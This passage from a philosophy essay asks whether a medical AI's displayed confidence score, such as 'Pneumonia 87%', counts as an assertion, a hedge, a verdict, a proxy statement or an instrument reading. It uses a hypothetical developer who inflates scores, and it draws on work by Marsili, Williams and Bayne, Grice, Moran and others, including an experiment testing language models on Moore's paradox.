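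In all these cases, a person uses the picture or graph to tell somebody something. An interface might instead only pass a number on. Marsili, in *Retweeting*, argues that reposting someone's message on social media is a form of quotation, which points to what another person said without stating agreement. A hospital's viewing software may do no more than this when it shows scores from another company's program. The display would then show that the program gave 87%, which is true even after the adjustment. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine suggests that reposting may also serve mainly to make a post more visible. The outline that some X-ray software draws around a lesion similarly directs the doctor's eye to part of the film.

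### Does the percentage weaken the claim?

Even if showing "Pneumonia" would assert the diagnosis, adding "87%" might prevent it from doing so. Marsili compares "Tomorrow I will buy you an elephant", which is a promise, with "Perhaps tomorrow I will buy you an elephant", which is not. "Perhaps" can turn an assertion into a mere supposition in the same way. van Elswyk, in *Hedging in discourse*, explains that a speaker who makes a plain statement signals knowledge by default, and that a hedge replaces this signal with a weaker one. Applied to the label, the argument runs as follows:

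1. A plain "Pneumonia" would signal that somebody knows the diagnosis.
2. "87%" signals something short of knowledge.
3. Someone who has signalled this can answer "Do you know it's pneumonia?" with "No, I told you it was 87%".
4. Anyone who can dismiss the challenge in this way has no discursive responsibility for the diagnosis.
5. So, by Marsili's definition, the label doesn't assert that the patient has pneumonia.

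The argument is convincing at 40% but less so at 99%, where many people would treat the number as a formality. It also concerns only the diagnosis. One could reply that showing "87%" weakens the commitment to the diagnosis of pneumonia but still commits somebody fully to the number.

*Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) offers a test for this. If someone asks "Who probably left the party?" and hears "Jane probably left the party", the answer is about what is probable, and someone who disagreed would say that Jane's leaving is improbable. If the question was "Who left the party?", the same answer is about who left, and "probably" is a hedge. Someone who disagreed could then say "No, only Jack left".

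Whether a number is the claim itself or a hedge on a diagnosis can depend on the question asked. If a doctor asks "How likely is pneumonia?" and hears "87%", the answer is a claim about likelihood, and a colleague can reply "No, it's 72%". If the doctor asks "What does this patient have?", the answer "Pneumonia, 87%" is a hedged diagnosis, and the colleague can reply "No, that's an old scar". The invented doctor asked the chatbot only about the film, so either reading is possible. The published claim is always about the number. Nobody asked a question to get the bare label, but the layout of the screen can suggest how to read it. A percentage in a column headed "Probability of disease" is a claim about likelihood, whereas one in small grey type after the name of a disease looks like a hedge.

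Someone who states a number may not be fully committed to it, even when the number is the topic. If a doctor glances at a film and says "I'd say 87%", and a colleague asks how she knows it isn't 80%, she can fairly reply that it was a rough estimate. By Marsili's test, she is not fully committed to 87. A developer who has published a validated figure can't fairly give that reply. If someone writes "87%, margin 81 to 92", they have to defend the range but don't have to defend 87 against 86.

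According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a hedge reduces the speaker's responsibility and also changes what the listener is entitled to conclude. A doctor who hears "87%" has grounds to consider pneumonia likely, but not to record it as settled.

Benton and van Elswyk doubt that commitment accounts can explain hedging. Those accounts define assertion by the obligations a speaker takes on, and it isn't obvious why revealing how little one knows should reduce those obligations. They find hedging easier to explain if speakers represent themselves as knowing what they assert. A defender of commitment accounts could answer that a speaker who admits to being unsure has already dealt with the challenge "Do you really know that?". Benton and van Elswyk's explanation is also difficult to apply to machines, because it requires somebody whose state of knowledge "87%" represents.

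### Estimates, predictions and guesses

Showing the score might be a speech act other than plain assertion. J. L. Austin used the term "verdictives", from the verdicts of juries and umpires, for acts that deliver a finding based on evidence. His examples include estimating, grading, ranking, diagnosing and "putting it at" a figure. Showing a score may belong in this group, since "the system puts it at 87%" is a natural description of what the screen shows.

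Some verdicts have official effects even when they are wrong, as an umpire's mistaken call still counts in the match. Suppose the invented hospital moves every patient with a score above 80% to the front of the queue. The inflated 87% then moves up a patient who would have kept waiting with the uninflated score of 72%.

Verdictives can be insincere. In Austin's example, a juror finds a defendant not guilty while believing the defendant is guilty, and the acquittal still stands. A skating judge who awards 8.7 while thinking the performance deserves 7.2 is also dishonest, although there may be no fact about skating that makes the 8.7 false. So the developer's 87% could be a dishonest estimate even if no fact makes it false.

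Even if the number is an estimate, it may also be an assertion. Marsili argues that people who swear that something is so also assert it, because it is natural to say that they claimed it and that they lied if they knew it was false. It is also natural to say that a surveyor who deliberately values a house at far more than it is worth has claimed it is worth that much, and has lied. If somebody at the company is giving an estimate through the screen, that person may well be asserting it.

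Machine-learning researchers call a classifier's output a prediction, though the patient already has pneumonia or doesn't. The display could still be a prediction of the laboratory result. People may predict things they don't know, but they have to admit it when they were wrong, and a forecaster who announces rain while expecting sunshine is insincere. It is harder to show that a prediction was wrong when it has a number attached, because a negative test contradicts an outright prediction of pneumonia but is compatible with "87%".

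A guess involves the least commitment, since the speaker can dismiss the question "How do you know?". But guesses can be insincere too, as the remark about the absent colleagues showed. A developer whose system calculates 72% but shows 87% is not offering its best guess. A company that sells X-ray-reading software to hospitals also cannot reasonably tell them afterwards that it was only guessing.

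### What a disclaimer cancels

Many journalists write in their Twitter profiles that a retweet is not an endorsement. Marsili thinks such notices work because a retweet never explicitly states agreement, so the person retweeting can rule out that interpretation. But in Marsili's example, someone who has said they agree that peas are legumes can't sensibly add that they never meant to express that belief. A notice can therefore cancel what people would otherwise infer from an act, but not what someone has explicitly stated.

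Suppose the hospital's screen displays the words "does not guarantee correctness". This rules out a guarantee, which is a stronger commitment than an assertion. Someone who says "The train leaves at six, but I can't guarantee it" has still asserted that it leaves at six. The notice also doesn't change what "87%" means, because that figure already allows for 13 errors in every 100 cases. If 28 in 100 such patients turn out not to have pneumonia, the company can't defend the figure by saying it never guaranteed correctness.

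Other disclaimers withdraw more. "Not a diagnosis" withdraws any claim that this patient has pneumonia, but not the percentage. LandingAI's warning that its score is not a probability of correctness removes the frequency reading, so a customer can no longer complain if fewer than 87 in 100 results scored 87% are right. The invented developer couldn't use that warning without withdrawing its own published claim, which the warning contradicts.

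Schlangen rejects "ChatGPT can make errors" as an explanation of how a conversation with a chatbot differs from a normal one, and prefers telling people to trust such a conversation as much as one in a dream. The milder notice is weak because every human speaker can make errors too, and people who admit this still make assertions. The notice also doesn't cover the developer's adjustment, because that was deliberate.

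Disclaimers are also some evidence of how people interpret what is being disclaimed. Marsili points out that a notice saying retweets aren't endorsements would be pointless if nobody read them as endorsements. Similarly, a warning beside a confidence score suggests that the system's makers expect users to rely on the score. It doesn't show that users take the score as an assertion, because people also rely on bathroom scales, which can carry warnings but don't assert anything.

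## Who, if anyone, is speaking

A commitment has to belong to someone. The software produced "Pneumonia 87%", but it may not be able to assert anything. The company can make assertions, but nobody there has seen the X-ray. Philosophers have mostly asked who is speaking when a chatbot replies, and some of their answers change when the output is only a number.

### Can anyone sanction the system?

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, set two requirements for being able to assert. A speaker's outputs must have a descriptive function, which means roughly that they serve to convey how things are, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to continue text fails the first requirement, because its outputs only have to be likely continuations. Further training for correctness may let it meet the first, but Butlin and Viebahn think it still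 fails the second.

An X-ray classifier meets the first requirement at least as well as a chatbot does. Developers train it on films with known diagnoses, and hospitals keep using it because its scores help show who is ill. The invented developer's adjustment makes this less clear, since the developer shows 87% to bring doctors to 72%, not to tell them how likely pneumonia is. But an output's function depends on what kind of output it is, and doctors use scores of this kind to find out how likely a disease is. In the same way, a liar's sentence belongs to a kind whose function is to inform.

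The second requirement is harder to meet. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that it involves:

1. Others keep track of how credible the speaker is.
2. The speaker is sensitive to this.
3. Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of a chatbot's mistakes, and its developers use people's ratings to train it, so it may meet the first two conditions. To show why those conditions are not enough, Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After a set number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its record of errors, but it still doesn't seem to assert anything.

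An X-ray system could easily work like this thermometer. Suppose doctors click "wrong" whenever a laboratory result contradicts a score, and after 50 clicks the software refits its calibration. The clicks change the system but don't harm it, because nothing is good or bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about something, before losing credibility could be bad for it. They see little reason to think current systems meet either condition.

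The third condition may seem too strict even for people. A dying person may lose nothing by being caught in a falsehood, but can still tell the family where the will is. A defender of the condition could reply that things can still go well or badly for this person, but not for an X-ray program.

The company meets all three conditions. Hospitals remember which products misled them, and the company monitors its reputation and loses sales when that reputation is bad. If a speaker must be open to sanction, the company is a much better candidate than its software.

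### Assertion by degrees

Williams and Bayne doubt that the capacity to assert is all or nothing. When a parent asks a toddler "What did you do today?" and the toddler answers "Zoo!", it is hard to say whether the answer is an assertion. The toddler may only partly understand the word, and may have little idea of what the parent knows or of what speakers owe their listeners. Williams and Bayne call such speakers "proto-asserters", meaning that they have only some of the features of people who assert things, or have them only to a limited degree.

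They think advanced chatbots are proto-asserters too. A chatbot can defend, explain and take back what it has said. It can also switch between informing, asking, warning and telling stories, and people worry about false statements presented as information but not about those in a story they asked for. Chatbots probably have some internal states that resemble beliefs, though the evidence is incomplete. On this view, the usual objections to chatbot assertion, such as that chatbots don't understand their words, show only that chatbots have these features in part.

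The thermometer with the button is a problem for this view. It meets two of the three conditions on sanction, so it might count as a proto-asserter too, and then the category would include almost anything. Williams and Bayne reply that sanction is only one feature among many. The thermometer can't defend its readings, use language in any other way or understand anything. They say that if it gained these abilities one by one, it would become less obvious that it wasn't even a proto-asserter.

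A bare label has no better claim to be an assertion than a thermometer reading does. A classifier can only pick a label and attach a number to it. It can't ask a question, pretend or give a reason. So "87%" could be part of a proto-assertion when the hospital's chatbot produces it but no assertion at all when it appears beside the film, even if both come from the same calculation.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, doubt that it makes sense to call something a speech act "in part", because promising, betting and asserting are things one either does or doesn't do. This seems right about single acts, but it doesn't refute Williams and Bayne, whose claim is about the capacity to perform them. A child can be partly able to promise without ever having made half a promise. Williams and Bayne still need to explain whether a particular reply is an assertion, because a doctor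 could know that a chatbot is partly able to assert without knowing whether the reply she received was an assertion.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that language models lack "discursive respect" and that more sophisticated behaviour would not supply it. In ordinary successful assertion, speakers show this respect by taking account of what their listeners want to know and trying to get it right for them. Anyone who shows us this respect in a shared activity is owed it in return. Since we owe language models no such respect, Almotahari concludes that they can't be showing it to us and therefore can't assert. People may instead learn from them as they learn from a reliable clock.

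The argument relies on the claim that we owe chatbots nothing. Someone who already regards them as partners in conversation will reject that claim, so the argument may not persuade the people it is aimed at. It is more convincing about the classifier, which calculates the same number whether a doctor is choosing an antibiotic or an engineer is testing the screen. The hypothetical developer thought about the doctors only to predict how they would discount the number.

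### What language models make of Moore's paradox

Williams and Bayne also suggest that chatbots have an implicit grasp of the norms of assertion, because they mostly behave in line with them. *Assertion and Belief*, a relevant experiment from October 2026, tested 12 language models on sentences like Moore's. Eleven were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, from the Qwen3.5, K2-Horizon and Gemma 4 families. The other was Claude Haiku 5.5.

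The researchers took 200 simple statements, such as "The side gate is closed", and added three different endings to each: "but I don't believe that", as in Moore's paradox, "but that's okay", and "but it isn't". They asked the models to imagine that someone called Robin had sincerely said each sentence, and to judge whether it made sense. Overall, the models accepted the "that's okay" sentences most often, then Moore's sentences, then the contradictions, which is the same order in which people rank them. Rewording Moore's sentences didn't generally make the models accept them more often, so the models were not just recognising familiar wording.

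In another test, Robin read the first half of the sentence aloud from a school worksheet and then added a comment. Reading aloud is not asserting, so Robin could sensibly say "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that". The models accepted this more often than when Robin asserted the sentence, by 53 percentage points when they could reason before answering and by 40 when they couldn't. For the sentence with "that's okay", the rises were only 6 and 15 points. Robin also said "It's my turn, but I don't believe that", which was not on the worksheet. Acceptance of that sentence fell by 4 points with reasoning and rose by 10 without. The models therefore responded mostly to whether Robin was asserting the words or reading them.

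The researchers next asked whether the models reach these judgements by thinking about the speaker. They described 12 situations that differed in what was true, what evidence Robin had, what Robin believed and what Robin was doing. In one task, a model rated how likely Robin was to say each of four sentences in each situation. In another, it was given a sentence and rated how likely Robin was to be in each situation. A listener who reasons about speakers should connect the two ratings, so that hearing a sentence rules out any situation in which Robin would never say it.

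In one situation, Robin has checked the gate and it looked closed, but a feeling makes Robin believe it is open. Most of the models predicted that Robin would say the gate was not closed, and ruled out Moore's sentence. Yet when given Moore's sentence, the same models accepted this situation as a possible explanation of it. With reasoning switched on, the models in each family kept between 27% and 58% of the situations they should have ruled out, compared with 2% to 34% without reasoning.

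The researchers also examined 1,741 of the models' written chains of reasoning. When Robin's sentence came without context, the models in 70% of the chains named Moore's paradox or stated that sincere assertion implies belief, and then rejected the sentence. The models never worked out from Robin's evidence and beliefs what Robin could properly assert. The researchers conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences rather than as a requirement on speakers.

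This gives some support to the view that models partly grasp the norms of assertion. They can tell an assertion from a reading, which a thermometer can't. But a model can recall a rule without being bound by it. Someone who has read the rules of chess can say that a move is illegal without ever having played, and the models were judging Robin's remarks, not making their own. Their failure to reason about Robin doesn't show that they can't assert, either. Toddlers make assertions but would do far worse on the test, and Williams and Bayne cite evidence that adults in conversation often rely on rough shortcuts instead of working out what others think. The models' written reasoning may not reflect how they reached their answers, and larger models might behave differently.

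The result is still relevant to the chatbot's "I am 87% confident". A model could correctly label it absurd for Robin to say "It's 87% likely, but I don't believe that", and still produce "87%" itself without drawing on anything like a belief.

### Speaking for the company

A display could be an assertion even if the software can't assert, because someone else may be asserting something through it. This is called a proxy assertion. A spokesperson who says "The City Council approves the expenditure" speaks for the council, even if she voted against it. The philosopher Philip Nickel, who first applied this idea to machines, compares them to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour and is responsible for what she says on the errand.

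Green and Michel develop the idea with two imaginary machines. Traffic I is a system of cameras that automatically sends speeding drivers letters giving their recorded speed, the limit and the fine. RobotCop is a police robot that patrols the hard shoulder, questions drivers and decides whether to fine them or let them off with a warning. Green and Michel think RobotCop can assert and warn on behalf of the police, because the best explanation of what it does includes beliefs and objectives. They think Traffic I is too simple to need that kind of explanation, so it only signals. In their terms, a signal is something designed to convey information, whether by people or by evolution. Odometers and tyre-pressure gauges signal, and so does the bright skin of a poisonous frog. A harmless frog with the same skin sends a false signal without lying.

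The X-ray classifier is much closer to Traffic I than to RobotCop. It has no objectives and can't use the idea of pneumonia for anything except producing the label. So on this account the software signals that pneumonia is 87% likely but doesn't assert it. Someone else may still be asserting it. A driver who receives the letter would naturally say that the town had told them they were speeding, even though no official had looked at the case. The town decided in advance that every driver above the limit should get such a letter, just as a company can decide what its screen will show for every film.

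Another philosopher, Arora, applies the idea of proxy assertion more widely. Williams and Bayne point out that Arora's account covers many simple talking machines, including clocks and thermometers. On this account, when a talking thermometer says "39 degrees", its maker is asserting that the temperature is 39 degrees.

Whether a score is spoken or displayed doesn't seem to matter. If a hospital's computer reads "Pneumonia 87%" aloud to a blind doctor, the company has hardly told that doctor anything it hasn't told the doctors who read the score on a screen. But if the voice makes no difference, a reading on an ordinary thermometer is also a statement by its maker. A maker who rigged a thermometer to read two degrees high would then be lying to everyone who used it. Some people may accept this, since they would certainly say that the maker had cheated them, but they would have to give up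 the idea that even a rigged thermometer reading can't be a lie.

### Does choosing the display make the developer a speaker?

Williams and Bayne raise two objections to treating chatbots as proxies. The first is that a chatbot usually speaks for nobody. When a station loudspeaker plays "Please mind the gap", a person chose those words, and when a phone reads out a text message from someone's brother, the brother wrote it. But nobody chooses or approves the particular sentences a chatbot generates. Traffic I avoids this problem because the authorities stand behind everything in its letters, but most chatbots have no such backing.

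This objection applies less to the invented developer's score than to a chatbot's sentence. The developer decided to show a percentage and wrote the rule that converts each raw number into the displayed figure. The developer therefore chose to show 87% whenever the raw number is 0.94, although nobody chose that figure for this patient in particular. Before any patient arrives, the developer can list every figure the screen could show and the raw number that would produce it, which no one could do for a chatbot's replies.

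There may be more than one possible speaker. The developer wrote the rule, but the hospital bought the system and gave it to its doctors, and another company may have written the viewing software. A spokesperson and her audience normally know who employs her, but a doctor who sees "Pneumonia 87%" may not know whether it has the authority of the developer, the hospital or both. The published claim helps identify the speaker, because in it the developer vouches for the figures. It is harder to treat a company as speaking through its scores if it disowns them in the documentation.

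But the developer's control over the display doesn't show that the display is speech. Thermometer makers also choose the scale, print the numbers and adjust the device until it reads correctly. They too could list in advance what it will show at every temperature. If choosing and tuning a display is enough to make someone a speaker, then thermometer makers are speakers too, and Arora is right about thermometers. If it isn't enough, the developer must have done something more than adjust the display to count as a speaker, since a maker can also adjust a thermometer to read high.

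Green and Michel discuss how Volkswagen designed cars to mask their exhaust emissions whenever they detected a test. They don't claim that the cars lied, but they do think a hypothetical RobotCop would lie if its designers had it tell drivers that its radar had caught them speeding, whether or not it had. The designers' intention is dishonest in both cases, but only the robot makes statements. A score such as "Pneumonia 87%" falls somewhere between an exhaust reading and a statement, so the comparison doesn't settle whether it is a statement.

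The second objection, which Williams and Bayne take from Butlin and Viebahn, is that a chatbot fits neither of the two kinds of proxy. Some proxies just read out a script and assert nothing themselves. Others, such as an experienced press officer, choose their own words to assert what their employer thinks. A chatbot does more than read out a script, but to be like the press officer, it would need the same understanding and beliefs that it would need to speak for itself. Calling it a proxy therefore wouldn't avoid the original problem.

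The first sort of proxy fits the bare label better, since the classifier has no freedom to depart from the developer's rule. But a script contains what its author wants to say, and the developer has nothing to say about this patient. The developer has provided something more like a form letter with a blank for the number. Organisations do make assertions with form letters, as when a bank's computer fills in a customer's balance. The comparison works best if the bank means to vouch for every figure its computer fills in, and a disclaimer can make it doubtful that the developer means to vouch for every score.

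### When nobody answers for the output

Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that simple voice assistants are proxies. A customer who orders chocolate through Alexa buys it from Amazon, and if socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. But Löhr thinks this stops being true for systems that go on learning after they are sold. He builds on a general worry about responsibility gaps, cases where people would normally hold someone responsible but no one can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias gave the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in a building. One day it leaves an executive waiting half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could neither predict nor control what the lift would do after months of learning.

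Löhr imagines a future Alexa that has spent a year adapting to its owner. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, complaining to Amazon seems out of place, because Amazon sold a product that has to learn from its mistakes. But a speaker who asserts something is answerable for it to a particular listener. If neither Amazon nor the software can answer for the remark, it looks like an assertion that nobody made. Löhr sees only two ways to resolve this. People could widen the idea of responsibility to cover the chatbot, which Löhr prefers, or they could conclude that the chatbot isn't speaking, which would leave them with no words for what it does.

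The argument may excuse Amazon too easily. If a company knows its product will often be wrong at first, it could build a warning into the product, and customers can blame the company if it doesn't.

There is no such gap for the 15 points that the invented developer added, because the developer knew exactly how the rule would change every score and intended that change. Nobody could have predicted the underlying 72% for this film, but the developer could test the system on thousands of other films to find out how often it was wrong. A gap would be more likely if the system kept learning from the hospital's own films after the sale and its scores drifted without anyone checking. A company could still be at fault for failing to check, and the law may hold it liable even if it was not at fault.

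Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify beliefs or actions only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. This sounds too strict for a score. A doctor who has compared a thousand labels with laboratory results has good reason to rely on the next one, even if the company that produced them has since gone bankrupt. But this doctor may be relying on the comparison rather than on anybody's word, as people do when they learn from experience which clouds bring rain. A doctor who has made no such comparison, and relies on the score because a hospital would surely not show an unreliable one, is trusting people.

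### Almost testimony, and make-believe

Freiman and Miller call some machine outputs "quasi-testimony", a term that avoids choosing a speaker. As Williams and Bayne report the definition, an output qualifies if people designed the machine to produce it in a way that seems to the audience much like testimony, and if it conforms to a norm similar to the one that would apply to testimony in the same setting. Examples include automatic airport announcements and the digital timestamps on photographs. If a timestamp qualifies, a label reading "Pneumonia 87%" on an X-ray should too.

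To count as quasi-testimony, an output should have to be subject to the norm but not obey it, just as lies are subject to the norm of assertion. If quasi-testimony had to obey the norm, and the norm requires accuracy, the inflated score of 87% would not count. But a camera whose clock is an hour slow surely produces the same kind of output as one whose clock is right.

Freiman and Miller defend their view by asking why an announcement should be an assertion when an airport employee makes it, but not when a computer makes the same announcement over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing either way. Freiman and Miller grant that the employee could be insincere and the computer could not, but think this doesn't matter here. It may not matter to passengers who only want to find their gate, but it matters a great deal to anyone asking whether the invented developer lied. Green and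 Michel also object that if the announcement is an assertion, there is no need for a separate notion of quasi-assertion.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, thinks machine outputs are literally meaningless and that people treat them as meaningful in a kind of make-believe. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, began typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion. Mallory instead compares her to someone who cries at a play while knowing the people on stage are actors.

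People can learn facts through make-believe. Someone who hears that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot learns where it is by imagining Italy as a boot. Mallory extends this to pocket calculators and other instruments, citing the philosopher Ernest Sosa, who describes a thermometer's readings as answers to questions about the temperature. On this view, a doctor who looks at "Pneumonia 87%" imagines asking how likely pneumonia is and getting an answer. Outside the make-believe, the score is just marks that vary with the X-ray, not an answer. The developer has built a misleading prop, which may be deceitful but is not a lie.

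Williams and Bayne object that this view puts chatbots on a level with calculators and ignores real differences between them. That objection doesn't rule out applying the view to a bare score, since a classifier has much more in common with a calculator than a chatbot does. A more serious problem is that reading a number off an instrument doesn't seem to involve pretending. A calculator's designers meant the marks on its display to be numerals, and users can read them as numerals without imagining that the calculator is talking. Pretence is easier to find in a chatbot's "I am 87% confident", which a doctor can respond to sensibly while doubting that anyone is there to be confident.

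Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that we need not pick one conception of assertion. Machine utterances satisfy some conceptions more fully than others, which is why chatbots seem to assert in one sense and not in another. This explains the disagreement well, but it creates a similar problem for the definition of lying. If a lie must be an assertion, and the inflated label is an assertion only in some senses, then the developer has lied in some senses and not in others. Anyone who wants a single verdict still has to say which sense of assertion matters for lying, and why.

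### Numbers a model writes and numbers computed from it

A language model can generate "87%" as part of its text, the same way it generates the words around it. An interface can also compute the number from the model's internal values and print it beside the output, as the X-ray system does with softmax. The two numbers may look the same on the screen, but the natural candidate for the speaker is different in each case.

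In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss a case in which Lucie's bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has computed her credit score as 550. Nothing in the network's structure makes this number about credit. With other training data, the same network could have learned to guess people's political views or favourite films. It became a credit scorer because its developers trained it to match the scores that human assessors had given to millions of past applicants.

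Cappelen and Dever separate what the output means from whether the system takes a stand on it, and they leave the second question open. They predict that existing theories of assertion will prove too closely modelled on people, and that philosophers will find a broader notion that fits machines. Williams and Bayne reply that someone would first have to produce the broader theory and show that it is better than the existing ones.

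Bernard Williams gave a reason to think that a system takes no stand on a number it computes. In a passage that Mallory quotes, he tied assertion to deciding whether to say what one believes. The classifier never decides whether to show its number. Softmax would produce a percentage for pneumonia even from a photograph of a cat. The developer did make such a decision, choosing to show 87% while believing that 72% was right.

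A model that writes its own confidence score has more freedom in how it answers. It can give a range, explain the figure or answer that it can't give a number. Williams and Bayne count these abilities towards proto-assertion. But this freedom also leaves the developer with less control over what the model writes, so the score is harder to treat as the developer's own statement.

A chatbot may write "I am 95% confident" while the interface prints a computed 75% beside it. This is more like a patient saying "I'm perfectly calm" while a monitor shows a pulse of 130 than like one speaker making two conflicting statements. Green and Michel point out that a scowl can signal anger even if the person didn't mean to scowl. Like the pulse or the scowl, the 75% may be good evidence of the model's state, but it isn't something the model has said. If a doctor asks the chatbot to defend the 75%, it may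 have no record of the figure, because the interface calculated it after the model had finished writing.

The invented hospital's chatbot mixes the two, because it writes its own words around the developer's figure. When it gives the number, the chatbot resembles someone reading from a script, but the script is in the first person. When an interpreter says "I am confident", the "I" refers to the client. If the chatbot's "I" likewise referred to the developer, the sentence would report the confidence of people who have never heard of this patient. If it refers to the software, the sentence attributes 87% confidence to a system whose own estimate is 72%.

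## The case for treating the score as an instrument reading

If "Pneumonia 87%" is an instrument reading, it doesn't need a speaker. A reading informs people because it varies reliably with what it measures, and nobody has to vouch for it. A driver can learn how much petrol is left from a fuel gauge because the needle falls as the tank empties. The gauge can stick or read high, and someone can tamper with it, but it can't be insincere. On this account, an honest 72% is a good reading, and the hypothetical developer's 87% comes from an instrument that someone has set wrongly.

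### Spots, bells and dials

Grice (1957), in *Meaning*, distinguished two senses of the word "mean". Spots on a patient's skin mean measles in the natural sense, so if the patient doesn't have measles, the spots didn't mean measles. Three rings on a bus's bell mean that the bus is full in the nonnatural sense, and they still have that meaning if the conductor has made a mistake and there are empty seats. The conductor also meant something by the rings, whereas nobody meant anything by the spots.

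The honest score is like the spots in that features of the film produce it, whatever anyone wants the doctor to believe. At most, it naturally means that the film belongs to a group in which 72 in 100 patients have pneumonia. It doesn't naturally mean that this patient has pneumonia, since 28 in 100 patients with that score do not.

By the same reasoning, the inflated score of "87%" naturally means that pneumonia is 72% likely. Natural meaning depends on how a sign is actually connected to the facts, and the adjusted screen shows 87% when the underlying estimate is 72%. The developer's rule changes the other figures too, so the screen shows 73% for a film with an even chance of pneumonia. A doctor who knew the rule could work out the original estimates, just as people can tell the time from a clock they know is always ten minutes fast.

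A clock that is ten minutes fast is wrong, and natural meaning alone can't explain why. We call it wrong because of what its numerals mean, and they have that meaning by convention. A fuel gauge likewise has a needle that moves with the petrol and a dial on which somebody printed "full" and "empty". Anyone who treats the score as an instrument reading therefore has to accept that "87%" means 87% in the nonnatural sense.

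That still doesn't show that anybody has claimed the number is right for this patient. Mallory discusses the philosopher Kendall Walton's example of cracks in a rock that happen to spell out the beginning of a story about three bears. People could follow and enjoy the story even if they knew nobody had written it.

### Informants and sources of information

The philosopher Edward Craig distinguishes informants from sources of information, and thinks that only informants have knowledge. Fricker develops the distinction in *Group Testimony?*. Someone up a tree who warns others that a predator is coming is an informant. Clocks, barometers and tree stumps are sources of information. People can be sources too, as when a friend's sunburned nose after a match shows that the afternoon was sunny.

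Words can also serve as a source. In another of Fricker's examples, the friend comes through the front door muttering "I forgot that sun cream!", and someone upstairs overhears. The listener learns about the weather, but the friend hasn't told them anything. So the word "Pneumonia" on a screen doesn't show that anyone is telling the doctor something.

Fricker thinks people trust informants but merely rely on sources. She borrows an example from Annette Baier, in which Immanuel Kant's neighbours use his regular habits as a clock. If Kant sleeps in, they may be late and disappointed, but he hasn't betrayed them. But if a neighbour asks him the time and he gives a false answer to spoil her morning, she can reasonably resent it. When a calibrated system shows 72% and the patient turns out to be healthy, the doctor may be disappointed but hasn't been betrayed, like the neighbours when Kant sleeps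 in.

Ernest Sosa has argued that reliability justifies both beliefs based on instruments and beliefs based on testimony. If he is right, we can't tell from a doctor's good reasons for believing a score whether the score is a reading or a statement.

Few doctors have checked a score's reliability themselves. The philosopher Sanford Goldberg has stressed that people who use instruments often depend on a social practice, because they expect others to have followed the norms that keep instruments reliable. This dependence doesn't turn readings into assertions. Train passengers rely on the brakes because they assume somebody inspects them, but the brakes still don't assert anything.

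### Telling and giving evidence

In *Problems of Sincerity*, Moran (2005) distinguishes telling people something from giving them evidence. A person's action can be evidence of a fact whether or not they know it is. But someone who tells people something has to know what kind of reason they are offering, and takes on the burden of explaining and justifying it.

Telling can matter even when better evidence is available. Moran points out that someone whose face shows their remorse more clearly than words could may still need to apologise, because in an apology they own up to the remorse and address it to somebody. In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran argues that a speaker who takes responsibility for the truth of a statement gives a reason for belief different in kind from ordinary evidence. If Moran is right, an X-ray program could become more accurate than any radiologist without coming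 any closer to telling doctors something.

*Critical Review of Richard Moran's The Exchange of Words* (Graham, 2020) sets out another of Moran's arguments, which concerns planted evidence. A detective who learns that someone left a cigarette butt in an ashtray to influence the investigation stops treating it as good evidence. But we don't stop believing people when we realise that they are speaking deliberately and want us to believe them. Moran concludes that what people tell us can't be just another kind of evidence.

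If doctors learned that the developer had raised the score to influence them, they would discount it, as the detective discounts the cigarette butt. They would also discount a colleague's "87%" if they learned that the colleague really thought 72%. Their reaction therefore doesn't show whether the score is evidence or a statement.

Graham also denies that planting evidence always spoils it, since someone might produce it for our benefit. *On the alleged perversity of the evidential view of testimony* argues that testimony is no weaker as evidence for being deliberate. A laboratory technician who stains a slide to make bacteria visible deliberately influences what the doctor will believe, and the stain makes the slide better evidence. The developer also meant to help, but the 87% is spoiled as evidence because doctors don't know about the change and so can't allow for it.

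### Testing the three displays

These contrasts suggest three marks of an instrument reading:

1. It varies reliably with what it measures.
2. Nobody intends the audience to believe it because they recognise that someone wants to inform them.
3. There is nobody to ask for reasons in the particular case.

Unlike the score, the developer's published claim is the same whichever patient is being examined. The developer wants customers to take its word, and customers can ask for the supporting study. Fricker argues that a group can be an informant if its members can jointly commit themselves to being trustworthy about a subject. A company that publishes figures about its own product could meet this condition.

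The bare label still has the first mark after the adjustment, because the number varies with the film. But a good radiologist's remarks also vary reliably with the film, so this mark alone doesn't make the label a reading.

The second mark needs more care because the developer wants doctors to learn from the label. But thermometer makers also want people to learn from thermometers, and for Grice that isn't enough. Speakers mean something in the nonnatural sense if they intend to produce a belief "by means of the recognition of this intention". Suppose a doctor finds the same scores in a log file that the developer never expected anyone to read. If the doctor compares them with laboratory results and finds them reliable, they are as useful as the scores on the screen, so their usefulness doesn't depend on recognising anybody's intention.

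Traffic lights are a possible counterexample. Grice thinks that a light's change to red nonnaturally means that traffic must stop, although it would be odd to say that the town authorities meant this by that particular change. The label could be a similar automatic sign. But if drivers learned that nobody had set up the light to direct traffic, it would no longer give them a reason to stop, whereas the doctor with the log file still has a reason to suspect pneumonia.

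The label largely has the third mark too, since the developer has no grounds to offer for this particular film. Someone may still answer for the system as a whole, for instance if the hospital's contract entitles it to complain about inaccurate scores. Doctors can rely on that arrangement even if nobody has told them anything about a patient. Graham makes a similar point about speed limits. Only the police can enforce them, but the prospect of enforcement gives every driver a reason to expect others not to go much too fast.

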